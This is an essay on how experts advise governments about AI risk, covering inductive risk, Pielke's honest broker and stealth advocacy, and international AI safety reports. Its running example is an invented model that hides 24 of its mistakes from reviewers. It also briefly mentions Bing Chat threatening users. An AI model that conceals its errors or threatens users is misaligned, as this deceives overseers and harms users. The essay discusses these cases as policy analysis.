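Suppose an evaluation organisation tests whether a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The evaluators conclude there is a 5% probability that it could, but a regulator wants a verdict of "dangerous" or "safe". If they wrongly call the model dangerous, people wait needlessly for a useful product, and if they wrongly call it safe, the developer releases a dangerous model.

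Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, and assume that a correct verdict costs nothing. Calling the model dangerous is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of that verdict is (1 − *p*) × *F*. The expected cost of calling it safe is *p* × *M*. It therefore pays to treat the model as dangerous when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

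Two evaluators who agree on the 5% can still disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. One considers it 99 times as bad, and the other nine times as bad.

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Threshold | Expected cost of "dangerous" | Expected cost of "safe" | Verdict at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.95 | 4.95 | Dangerous |
| 9 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 | Safe |

Both could sign the same technical report, and the regulator would get opposite advice depending on which of them wrote the last line.

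The 5% also depends on choices like the ones the pathologists made. Suppose the evaluators asked the model for help 40 times, and 6 answers were clearly good enough for a novice, 26 were useless and 8 were borderline. The success rate is 15% if the borderline answers count as failures and 35% if they count as successes. The estimated probability of danger might be 3% in the first case and 12% in the second.

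Small tests can also miss rare successes. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing 50 times in a row. Douglas describes the same problem in the dioxin study, where groups of 50 rats were too small to reveal a 1% rise in cancer. Evaluators can add attempts more easily than toxicologists can add rats, but they still have to decide when to stop.

### Leaving the verdict to others

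In *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first premise. He argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and let the people who use the results decide whether to act on them. The evaluators in the example would report only the 5% probability. A minister with a threshold of 1% would restrict the model and one with a threshold of 10% would allow it, each according to their own values. This is much better than a verdict alone, especially when many people with different needs will use the same result.

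Rudner had expected this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so must still decide how sure to be of that hypothesis. This argument seems hasty, since people can give a rough estimate without claiming to be sure of it. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with the critics who faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion on practical grounds. Advisers have to express their results in a form that policymakers can use, and she thinks they can't do this without making value judgments.

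Douglas's point about earlier choices is a stronger objection to Jeffrey. If the evaluators count the borderline answers as successes and report 12%, a minister with a threshold of 10% will restrict the model. If they count them as failures and report 3%, the same minister will allow it. Whoever graded the eight borderline answers has then decided the policy, without the minister knowing there was a choice to make.

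Jeffrey's division of labour also fails when a law attaches a fixed consequence to a finding. Adler's review in The New Atlantis gives the example of the US Clean Air Act, under which the EPA must regulate a pollutant once it finds a risk to public health. In the 1970s, the agency had to spend resources regulating lead from smelters, although car exhausts were well known to be the greater threat. Adler thinks such laws encourage interest groups to fight over the science instead of the policy. A law that automatically banned any AI model found to be dangerous would put evaluators under the same pressure from interest groups.

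Betz (2013) gives a different reply in *In defence of the value free ideal*, arguing that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions by stating their uncertainties and wording their findings carefully. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The evaluators could report a probability "between 3% and 12%, depending on how one grades eight borderline answers". Hardly anyone could call that false, so the evaluators would have little risk of error left to weigh.

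Hedging does deal with the hidden grading decision, but it makes claims vaguer and so less useful. A range from 0% to 100% could never be wrong, but it wouldn't help a minister decide anything. Experts have to decide how much precision to give up, and that means weighing the harm of misleading people against the harm of leaving them without help. The philosopher Stephen John also disputes Betz's example. He argues in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims, so the original problem remains.

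The economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed in 2015 that experts should map the policy options together with the value assumptions behind each. This works well in the example. At a probability of 5%, restricting and allowing the model have equal expected costs when a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so the evaluators can tell the regulator that anyone who thinks a miss is worse than that should restrict the model. If they trust only the range from 3% to 12%, they can still say that, for any probability in that range, people who consider a miss more than about 32 times as bad should restrict the model and people who consider it less than about seven times as bad should allow it. For everyone in between, it may be worth paying for more tests.

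The evaluators don't even have to agree among themselves on how bad a miss would be. But they have still made some value judgments by reducing deaths, delays and lost income to two numbers and by considering only two courses of action.

### Does the menu include a pause?

Nobody can list every possible policy on AI, so a broker has to leave most of them out. Suppose a minister receives a paper that describes reporting duties, audits and licensing. Licensing looks drastic in that list, but it would look like a compromise if the paper also described a pause in AI development. If the paper leaves out the option of no new regulation, it presupposes that the government should act, and opponents of regulation can fairly complain that the broker has already decided against them.

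Brokers who leave out an option because it seems unrealistic can make it less realistic. Whether a pause in AI development is realistic, for example, depends partly on how many people support it, and officials are unlikely to support something that never appears in their briefing papers. Including every proposal is not neutral either, because a full page on an idea that almost nobody defends makes it look better supported than it is.

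The wording of an option also matters. A "pause" could mean a six-month agreement among a few companies or an indefinite worldwide ban, and a broker who dislikes pauses can easily describe the version that is hardest to defend.

Ruth's invented panel did fairly well on this count, since its paper included both a pause and leaving the matter to the companies. The paper left out public ownership of the strongest systems, though, and limits on publishing model weights. Perhaps public ownership wouldn't have occurred to any of the four members, but a trade unionist might have raised it in the first meeting.

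### Pielke's critics

Pielke's remedy is to give the job to a committee with a broad range of views. Bruce Smith is unconvinced. In his 2008 review "Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?", published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he calls an honest broker with no agenda, institutional interest or prior values "a unicorn". He points out that Pielke accuses the IPCC of stealth advocacy even though it is just such a committee. He also doubts that Pielke's categories help with real cases, because a body like the IPCC may play several roles in different parts of its work.

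Smith thinks open partisans can give good advice. At a conference in Washington in 2003, he asked the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they would turn to most often for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist. They said a lobbyist knew the subject, presented both sides fairly, answered quickly, and would lose his or her reputation by giving them false information. Only two people gave this account, but the incentive they described is plausible. It would probably work less well for warnings about AI catastrophe, because a lobbyist who misjudges a danger that may be decades away can keep a good reputation for a whole career.

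Lackey (2008), in *Scientists and Democracy*, found Pielke's case for the honest broker compelling. He expects a broker to describe the consequences of each choice as accurately as possible and in a policy-neutral way. He doesn't address the problem of inductive risk. But an official comparing four policies needs somebody to attempt a neutral description of their consequences, even if nobody can do it perfectly.

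Dotson would replace the honest broker with the "thoughtful partisan", an idea he takes from political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom thought that no expert has the time, information or value-free viewpoint to identify the correct policy, and that all analysis serves some group. Thoughtful partisans admit this and work openly for certain interests, but they look for arrangements that opponents could also accept. Unlike Pielke's issue advocates, they don't try to narrow the public's choice.

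Dotson's main example is the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts. Firms in the state pay fees for using toxic chemicals, which could tempt them to hide what they use or to switch to a less familiar poison. The institute's scientists help firms find safer substitutes they can afford, without first having to prove exactly how harmful each chemical is. Some firms that once opposed the scientists have become their allies.

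An AI researcher who favours strict regulation could take the same approach by helping companies design audits that protect their trade secrets. That might remove one reason for opposing compulsory audits, and the researcher wouldn't have to pretend to be indifferent. However, Dotson concedes that this approach tends to produce small changes. Someone who believes that only a pause can prevent a catastrophe may see years of work on audits as a distraction. The researcher also needs companies willing to cooperate, and Massachusetts used fees to encourage cooperation.

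The critics are right that no adviser is completely neutral, but advisers differ greatly in how much they leave others to decide. An evaluator who writes only "dangerous" has made the regulator's value judgment, while one who reports the estimate, the eight borderline answers and the ratio at which the verdict changes has left most of that judgment to the regulator. Similarly, a broker who explains why certain options are missing, and describes a pause in terms its supporters would accept, influences the minister less than one who offers two versions of a favourite policy. Pielke's distinction therefore still holds as a matter of degree, and people can compare how neutral two reports are even if neither is perfectly neutral.

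### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

How much evidence a government should have before it regulates AI is a question about inductive risk, though people often argue as if it were only about respect for science. In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced AI models, and wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers called for evidence-based AI policy. They argued that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

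In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply that a high bar for evidence favours delay, partly because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant sometimes threatened users after its release in February 2023, and the company fixed the problems without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study harms less when they are hard to measure, and a technology can look safe until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

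Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They also note that the 17 researchers' 2024 article did not disclose that five of them had ties to technology companies. A longer 2025 version of the group's case lists company posts held by many of its authors.

The comparison with tobacco shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that it is wrong to demand evidence about AI. By the mid-1960s, researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the industry denied it. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI systems will escape human control, and a government that acts on a mistaken forecast can do serious harm too.

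Their more persuasive argument is about rules that produce evidence, such as a duty to report accidents. Waiting for more evidence before passing these rules makes that evidence harder to get. They list 15 such measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the United Kingdom had only one of these in place, a government institute for AI.

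The threshold formula shows why it makes little sense to require the same probability of danger for every policy. Suppose that registering a harmless model does 0.01 units of harm in wasted effort, and failing to register a dangerous one does 1 unit because the authorities notice the danger too late. Registration is then justified if the probability of danger is above about 1%. If an unnecessary pause would do 5 units of harm and failing to pause when necessary would do 20, a pause is justified only above 20%. A government could therefore consistently require registration and refuse a pause on the same evidence.

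The two groups' positions are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group acknowledged in 2025 that people have used evidence-based policy as an excuse for inaction, and it asked governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone rules on what developers may do with their systems.

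AI safety researchers can disagree about who should bear the risk of error while the evidence is incomplete. If regulators must prove that a model is dangerous before restricting it, the public bears most of that risk. If developers must prove that it is safe, the risk falls on them and on the people who would have used it. More testing would reduce the risk of error, but a government told that the chance of harm was 5% would still have to decide who should bear the remaining risk.

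## Advocacy presented as neutral science

Pielke (2010) writes in *Stealth Issue Advocacy* that stealth advocates use the authority of science to hide a political agenda. A minister can allow for an adviser's values if the adviser is open about them, but a stealth advocate prevents this by claiming to be neutral.

### What counts as stealth advocacy

Ruth, the invented researcher whose model hid 24 mistakes in 200 tasks, could influence a licensing bill in several ways without engaging in stealth advocacy. If she writes an article asking parliament to pass the bill, she is an open advocate. Pielke writes in *The Most Important Questions for Scientists to Ask About Advocacy* that whether scientists should advocate at all is a trivial question, because of course they should. If she studies concealment because AI frightens her, she has values, like anyone who picks a research topic. If she reports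 42 hidden mistakes instead of 24 and corrects the number as soon as a colleague notices, she has made an honest error, even though the wrong number helped the bill.

Suppose instead that she tells a parliamentary committee she is there only to answer factual questions. She doesn't mention that reviewers with the activity logs caught 21 of the 24 cases, because she fears the committee would settle for audits. This is stealth advocacy, because her preference for licensing has changed what she reports and the committee has no reason to suspect it.

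*Biodiversity as stealth policy advocacy* (2022) argues that both defenders and critics of the value-free ideal of science should resist stealth advocacy, because even critics who allow values a role in research need those values to be open to debate.

Writers disagree about whether stealth advocacy has to be deliberate. Jasanoff writes in *American Scientist* that Pielke's worst offenders may not admit their advocacy even to themselves. *The conundrum of agenda-driven science in conservation* uses the term "agenda-driven science" only when people intentionally break professional norms to promote an outcome. The wider definition is better for judging a report, because the audience is misled either way. Accusing the report's author of dishonesty requires the narrower definition and much more evidence.

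### Why Pielke considers it the most harmful role

Adler notes that an issue advocate may work for a think tank, a trade association or an activist group. Listeners can then allow for the employer's aims, which they cannot do with a stealth advocate. Pielke worries even more about what happens when listeners discover the advocacy, because he expects them to see scientific advice as simply politics and to lose sight of what science can offer. In his book's closing chapter, he adds that political debates turn into debates about science, while science becomes politicised.

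If Ruth says that her data require licensing, a committee member who opposes licensing has to attack her data. The member could argue with her preference for licensing instead if she admitted to it.

In his review for Issues in Science and Technology, Smith tells Pielke not to worry, because policymakers assume that everyone has an interest and aren't troubled by it. This is probably true of experienced congressional staff, but it is less likely to be true of a voter, or of a new minister reading a technical report on a subject that few people understand.

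An example Pielke gave in 2010 shows how easily the charge of stealth advocacy can go too far. Jane Lubchenco, who then ran the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, had complained of a "well-orchestrated" effort to confuse people about climate change. She said her agency's role was to inform people and that she didn't see it as trying to convince them of something. Pielke replied that she obviously wanted to convince them. He was right, but trying to persuade people of a fact doesn't make a scientist an advocate, and the remarks he quotes defend the factual claim that the climate is changing without recommending any policy.

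### The charge against the climate panel

Pielke's most prominent target is the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, which promises to be neutral on policy. It made that promise partly because of an early dispute. At first the panel was also meant to debate possible responses to climate change. According to Pearce and Mahony (2023), some developing countries feared that Western countries, which dominated climate science, would use these debates to dictate policy. In 1990, a separate committee took over the negotiations and the panel went back to assessing science. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* describes how this division strengthened the panel's view of itself as a scientific body.

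Pielke (2005), in *More Politics and IPCC*, objected that the IPCC's chairman, R. K. Pachauri, had served as scientific adviser to a report with very specific demands, including that the G8 countries get 25% of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Pielke saw a clear conflict between advocating a position in international negotiations and giving those negotiations impartial guidance. The complaint is reasonable, though Pachauri had publicly put his name to the report. Mixing the two roles openly damages an institution's appearance of neutrality but does not show that its assessments are slanted.

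The more serious charge is against the assessments themselves. Pielke made it most recently in *IPCC at the Crossroads* (2025), which the American Enterprise Institute, the conservative think tank where he now works, republished from his newsletter. He supports the IPCC in principle and thinks its volume on physical science has mostly "played things straight" in the areas he knows, but he calls the volume on impacts deeply politicised.

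Pielke's best example is hurricane damage in the United States, adjusted for growing wealth. The physical science volume cited one study that found a rising trend, and Pielke lists eight others with contrary results that it left out. He also counts 379 references in the volume's section on tropical cyclones, of which 70, about 18%, are to papers by five of the chapter's own authors.

Smith answered the original charge by saying that the panel is already the kind of broad committee Pielke recommends. That doesn't answer this charge, since a broad committee can still choose its sources badly. Other explanations deserve more weight. The panel's sixth assessment had to deal with more than 500,000 articles, compared with about 1,000 for the first, so it inevitably left out most of what it might have cited. Specialists in a small field also cite themselves because they wrote much of the literature.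 And the panel's authors may have thought the study they cited was better, a possibility Pielke leaves out when asking whether the panel was ignorant or deceptive.

Pielke also has a stake here, since he is an author of four of the eight omitted studies. He discloses this, and anyone can check his list. If omissions across many chapters consistently made climate damage look worse, he would have good evidence of bias. One badly sourced passage is weaker evidence, because an overworked committee could produce it by accident.

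### Policy preferences in scientific words

Robert Lackey, a former fisheries biologist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, thinks scientists often advocate through their choice of words. In *Science, Scientists, and Policy Advocacy* (2007), he calls the result "normative science", meaning science developed, presented or interpreted on the basis of an assumed and usually unstated policy preference. He considers it stealth advocacy even when the scientist doesn't intend to advocate.

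His examples include "degradation" and "improvement". A clear-cut forest is degraded habitat for spotted owls but improved habitat for black-tailed deer, so he wants scientists to write "change", "increase" or "decrease" instead. He particularly dislikes "ecosystem health". Nearly everyone prefers a healthy person to a sick one, but people disagree about whether a malarial swamp is healthier than the rice paddy that replaces it, so calling either one healthy expresses a policy preference in medical terms.

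A shorter essay by Lackey in a university magazine drew a good objection from a reader, who argued that a scientist can say objectively that a huge clear-cut would degrade a stream for salmon. The phrase "for salmon" names the standard, so someone can agree that the habitat would get worse for the fish and still want the timber.

The same test works on the vocabulary of AI policy.

| Wording | What it leaves unsaid | Wording that a reader can check |
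|---|---|---|
| "The model is safe" | Safe against what, and how little risk is enough | "It gave useful help with 1 of 100 requests about viruses, and the developer's limit is 2" |
| "A responsible release" | Which duties the developer met | "Outside testers had six weeks with the model before its release" |
| "An unacceptable risk" | Who refuses to accept it | "We would not accept this risk" |
| "Premature regulation" | What would make it timely | "Regulation before anyone has measured how often models hide mistakes" |

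"Safe" is a useful word, but it needs a stated standard because it combines a measurement with a decision about how much risk to tolerate. "Responsible" is worse because it praises the developer, and deleting it from a technical report would rarely remove any information. "Unacceptable risk" is easier to recognize as a judgement, though it can suggest that everyone has made the same one. If a law defines the term, an evaluator can apply that definition as a science arbiter and leave debate over it to the legislature.

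Lackey's advice can be taken too far. A report on a model that helps people make a lethal virus doesn't need a neutral word for "dangerous", because its readers agree that an epidemic would be bad. Loaded words mislead mainly when people disagree about the goal, as they do about open access to models or the downsides of a delay.

### Signs that outsiders can check

Outsiders can't see a researcher's motives, but they can compare a report with the work behind it. The easiest thing to look for is a recommendation that doesn't follow from the finding. A reader can list what else would have to be true for it to follow. Ruth's 24 hidden mistakes justify a licensing law only if such mistakes do serious harm, licensing would prevent many of them, and preventing them is worth the delay. If her report neither states nor supports these assumptions, the recommendation came from something other than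 the data.

Policy options that a report omits without giving a reason are harder to spot. To find them, the reader needs to list the proposals made in the public debate or a government consultation and ask which of them the same finding would support. Ruth's results support compulsory activity logs at least as much as licences, so a report that recommends licensing without considering logs should explain what is wrong with them.

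Selective reporting is the hardest problem to detect, because outsiders cannot see the missing results. Suppose a group runs 20 independent tests for dangerous behaviour, at the usual 5% significance level, on a model that has none. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the group publishes a false alarm without the other 19 results, it misleads the public even if it analysed that test correctly. A company that publishes only its reassuring results misleads the public in the other direction. Outsiders can check plans, logs or earlier drafts for signs of unpublished tests, and preregistration would make this much easier.

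Each of these signs can have an innocent cause, such as a word limit or a lost file. They become more convincing when they recur across several reports and always favor the same policy. That pattern shows that the reports are slanted, but it doesn't show that anyone slanted them on purpose.

### Two hard cases

Many technical papers end with a paragraph on policy. Imagine a paper that measures how often auditors catch hidden mistakes with and without access to logs, and ends by saying that "regulators should therefore give auditors access". The recommendation is stated openly, but the word "therefore" makes an opinion about trade secrets and costs look like a result of the measurement. If the researchers wrote that they favour access because they think better detection is worth the loss of confidentiality, they would be openly advocating in that paragraph. Researchers often include such a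 paragraph out of habit, because journals and funders like to see practical implications. A careless "therefore" in one paper is a small fault, but a research group has an agenda if it ends every paper with the same demand, whatever it found.

Calling for more research before anyone regulates is a policy recommendation, even though it sounds neutral, because developers carry on under the existing rules in the meantime. This is why the dispute over evidence-based AI policy became so heated. Some people who ask for more research sincerely want to know the answer, and they can usually say which study they are waiting for, when it will finish and what result would change their minds. For example, a researcher might advise waiting a year for a larger study and then introducing licences if it shows that models hide more than 5% of their mistakes. Someone who can't name any result that would justify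 regulation is using research to delay it.

Likewise, a person may want to halt AI development until research has proved it safe. If no conceivable experiment would satisfy that person, they are in effect demanding a permanent ban.

### An attempt to measure roles from citations

Tran and colleagues studied these roles using 2,664 public comments on AI regulation. They started with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, as well as duplicates from mass campaigns.

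They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the citations, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. They compared its results with hand-labelled comments. It found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their type, and about four-fifths of what it returned was correct. They then sorted the sources with fixed rules and searches of academic databases, and used a second model and manual checks for the rest. The table shows how often each type of commenter cited sources compared with businesses, for comments of equal length.

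| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.19 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.20 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 2.84 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13 | 3.33 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance, including those in the legal citations of universities and government bodies and in the research citations of trade associations.

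Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half of the 779 commenters did so at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. Businesses were not especially prone to self-citation. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

Tran and colleagues conclude from these patterns that civil society organisations act as honest brokers and businesses as issue advocates, while universities and government bodies are closer to science arbiters. The data can't support this conclusion because they cover the sources a comment cites, not the policy options it endorses. A company could describe four ways to regulate its products, cite nothing and be classed as an issue advocate. Tran and colleagues assign these roles even though they call their measures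 indicators of a comment's capacity to broaden the evidence.

A document that cites many papers can still be very one-sided. Furnas and colleagues studied congressional committees and think tanks aligned with the two American parties, and found that only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both sides. Either side could cite hundreds of papers without giving a regulator a balanced picture.

Self-citation is ambiguous here, as in the climate panel's case, because an organisation that did the only study of a problem has to cite itself. A better method would be to list the options under discussion in each consultation, then record which ones each comment describes, which it recommends, and whether it cites evidence against its recommendation. A language model could probably do much of this coding, though people would have to check it carefully.

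### The accusation as a political weapon

The charge of stealth advocacy is useful in politics because it can discredit someone without anyone having to answer their findings. Pielke has made this charge and faced it. *More on Real Climate as Honest Broker*, a post on the blog where he used to write, criticised the climate scientists behind the website RealClimate for appearing to mix brokering with advocacy. The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth, reviewing Pielke's work for *Science* in 2010, accused him of politicising climate science. *Pielke Jr Joins Red Team, Defends Trump, Critiques Mainstream Climate Report*, published on the partisan left-wing site Daily Kos, called his moderate image a "facade".

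In 2015, the Democratic congressman Raúl Grijalva asked several institutions about the outside funding of scientists who had testified on climate change, including Pielke. Pielke answered that he had never received money from a fossil fuel company, that he had disclosed his funding when he testified, and that he had written a book calling for a carbon tax and publicly supported President Obama's proposed carbon regulations. He thought Democrats had singled him out because he disputes the link between emissions and the rising cost of disasters.

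Pielke's public support for a carbon tax makes it hard to cast him as a secret opponent of climate policy, though it doesn't prove him right about disasters. But he has also judged other scientists by their associations. In *UN Abandons Science and Hires Climate Change Zealots Who Damn the Facts*, he attacked the IPCC's choice of authors for its next chapter on extreme events before they had written it, complaining that the choice put "media hits, climate litigation, and energy advocacy" above rigorous science. His complaint about the hurricane studies is much better, because a sceptical reader can look up the eight papers and judge whether the panel should have cited them.

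The charge would be just as convenient in a dispute over AI, where a company embarrassed by a test could call the testers activists, and a campaigner could dismiss an economist who doubts a forecast as an industry mouthpiece. Accusers should have to name the policy that the researcher is secretly promoting, quote the claim to neutrality and point to the missing result or option. A company could do all of this if Ruth had kept the 21 detected cases from the committee, but it couldn't do so for her newspaper article in favour of the bill.

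## Expert reports with and without policy recommendations

Two international groups of experts now assess the evidence on AI for governments without recommending any policy. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, chairs one group and co-chairs the other. He has also put his name to several documents that recommend policies to governments. The groups' reports and these documents draw on similar research and share some authors, so comparing them shows fairly well what experts gain and lose by leaving recommendations out.

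### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, wanted a shared scientific account of general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report* followed, with a first edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Neither edition recommends policies. The second includes an account of who wrote it and how (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

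Britain chose Bengio as chair, and he leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Governments advise through a separate panel, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and the European Union. The panel comments on a full draft, as do senior academics, civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The writers have full discretion over the text, including which comments to accept, and the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, but no government can delete a sentence. Governments have much more power over the IPCC, whose summary for policymakers they approve line by line.

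The report's contributors hold a range of views, which counts against the suspicion that worried scientists wrote it for one another. The writing group includes Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who took opposite sides in the dispute over evidence-based AI policy, and Sayash Kapoor, who thinks AI is a normal technology. Kapoor's co-author Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser.

Where experts disagree, the report describes the competing views. On jobs, for example, it says that some economists expect new work to make up for the losses, while others expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages considerably. A minister reading that passage learns that economists differ, but not how many are on each side. The report also doesn't attribute dissenting opinions to named people. A disclaimer says only that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any other contributor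 or the governments that supported it.

Bengio and colleagues give little argument for leaving out recommendations. They say they want to support informed policymaking, and they describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. To recommend a policy, the writers would have to decide which mistake is worse, and a team that includes both Casper and Bommasani would probably struggle to agree.

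The writers still had to decide which risks to cover. The 2025 edition discussed bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition drops these subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly because a new UN panel would cover the broader effects of AI. The division is sensible, but a minister who reads only the 2026 edition will learn much more about biological weapons than about biased hiring software.

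### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2025 and asked it for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI. It published its first findings in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* on 1 July 2026.

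Governments had more influence over who sits on this panel than over who writes the *International AI Safety Report*. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly voted to appoint them for three years. The members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records that Ukraine still had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, because of his links to a state-owned bank.

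Once appointed, the members had full control of the text. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. They split into seven working groups, and members could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, gave money or other help.

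The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. According to the disclaimer in its report, the report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point, but the disclaimer doesn't identify who disagreed or about what. When the Assembly appointed the panel, Britain urged the members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it.

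Ressa told the General Assembly in June 2026 that when 40 scientists have to agree, they build towards the centre, and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She concluded that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). That doesn't follow, because negotiation removes unusually reassuring claims as well as unusually alarming ones. A panel member who thinks the dangers are exaggerated could just as well call the report a ceiling.

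### Why the panel makes no recommendations

Reporters at the launch repeatedly asked why the panel made no recommendations. In the United Nations transcript of the briefing, Bengio answers that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. He thinks truth and preferences are different things, and that mixing them harms the truth. The UN has therefore left policy preferences to a separate body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments look for common ground. Mila gives the same explanation for the panel's lack of recommendations.

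Ressa's reason was more practical. Because the report doesn't prescribe anything, she said, it is "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

A reporter for the news agency AFP objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change and that this hadn't worked. Bengio replied that scientists can take part in policy debates outside the panel, as he and Ressa do. He also cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example of what happens when evidence and preferences mix.

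That example shows that leaving out recommendations isn't enough to keep politics out of a report, which is not the lesson he drew. The IPCC doesn't recommend policies either, but governments still fought over its summary because they have to approve it. It probably matters more that the experts on both AI reports decide the final text.

### Documents that tell governments what to do

The model for the prescriptive documents is "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, and 23 co-authors published in the journal *Science* in May 2024. SciTechDaily described a call by leading AI scientists for strict governance, which also criticised the lack of progress since the Bletchley summit, and the *Science* paper covered both points in detail. It recommended that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research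 budgets on safety and ethical use. It also called on governments to require the registration of advanced systems and the reporting of accidents, and to be ready to license development or halt it if models showed worrying abilities. In September 2024, Bengio was again among a group of leading scientists who urged governments to work together to regulate AI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *AI could soon be beyond our control*.

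The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, and a paper from that September about an intelligence explosion both recommend policies. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI research and so produce better systems at an accelerating rate. Bengio and Hinton wrote the paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Researchers at those two companies know more than most people about how much AI already contributes to AI research, but their employers have a commercial interest in any rules that follow.

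The *International AI Safety Report* handles the same possibility very differently. Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. A reader can use that passage to argue for emergency measures or for patience.

Everyone who wrote the prescriptive documents was openly an issue advocate in Pielke's sense. Such documents are also easier to agree on, because anyone who dislikes the recommendations can decline to sign. The 25 names on the *Science* paper show that some eminent scientists wanted licensing powers, but they are little evidence of what the rest of the field wanted. A neutral report has to be acceptable to people who would never have signed that paper, so agreement on the facts in it is more informative.

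### California and Singapore

Some expert groups make policy recommendations without endorsing a particular law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice of this kind after he vetoed SB 1047. The academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the group that published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, and Bommasani was a lead writer. The group favoured more transparency from developers, risk assessments by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting accidents, but did not argue for or against any particular bill.

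The California report narrowed Governor Newsom's choices, as issue advocates do, by recommending a direction, but it left him to decide how far to go. Three months later he signed SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require outside audits. Newsom had asked for the experts' advice, which makes their role easier to defend than if they had volunteered it.

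The Singapore Consensus makes recommendations about research but not about laws. It came out of a conference that Singapore organised in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call it "not a policy document". Its steering committee includes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The committee also includes Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and several leading Chinese scientists. Contributors include people from the campaign group ControlAI and from Meta, Huawei and ByteDance.

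People who disagree strongly about regulation can agree on research because, as the steering committee argues in its executive summary, most of it helps everyone and takes little competitive advantage away from anyone. A company that opposes licensing may still want a good way to stop its AI agents from following malicious hidden instructions.

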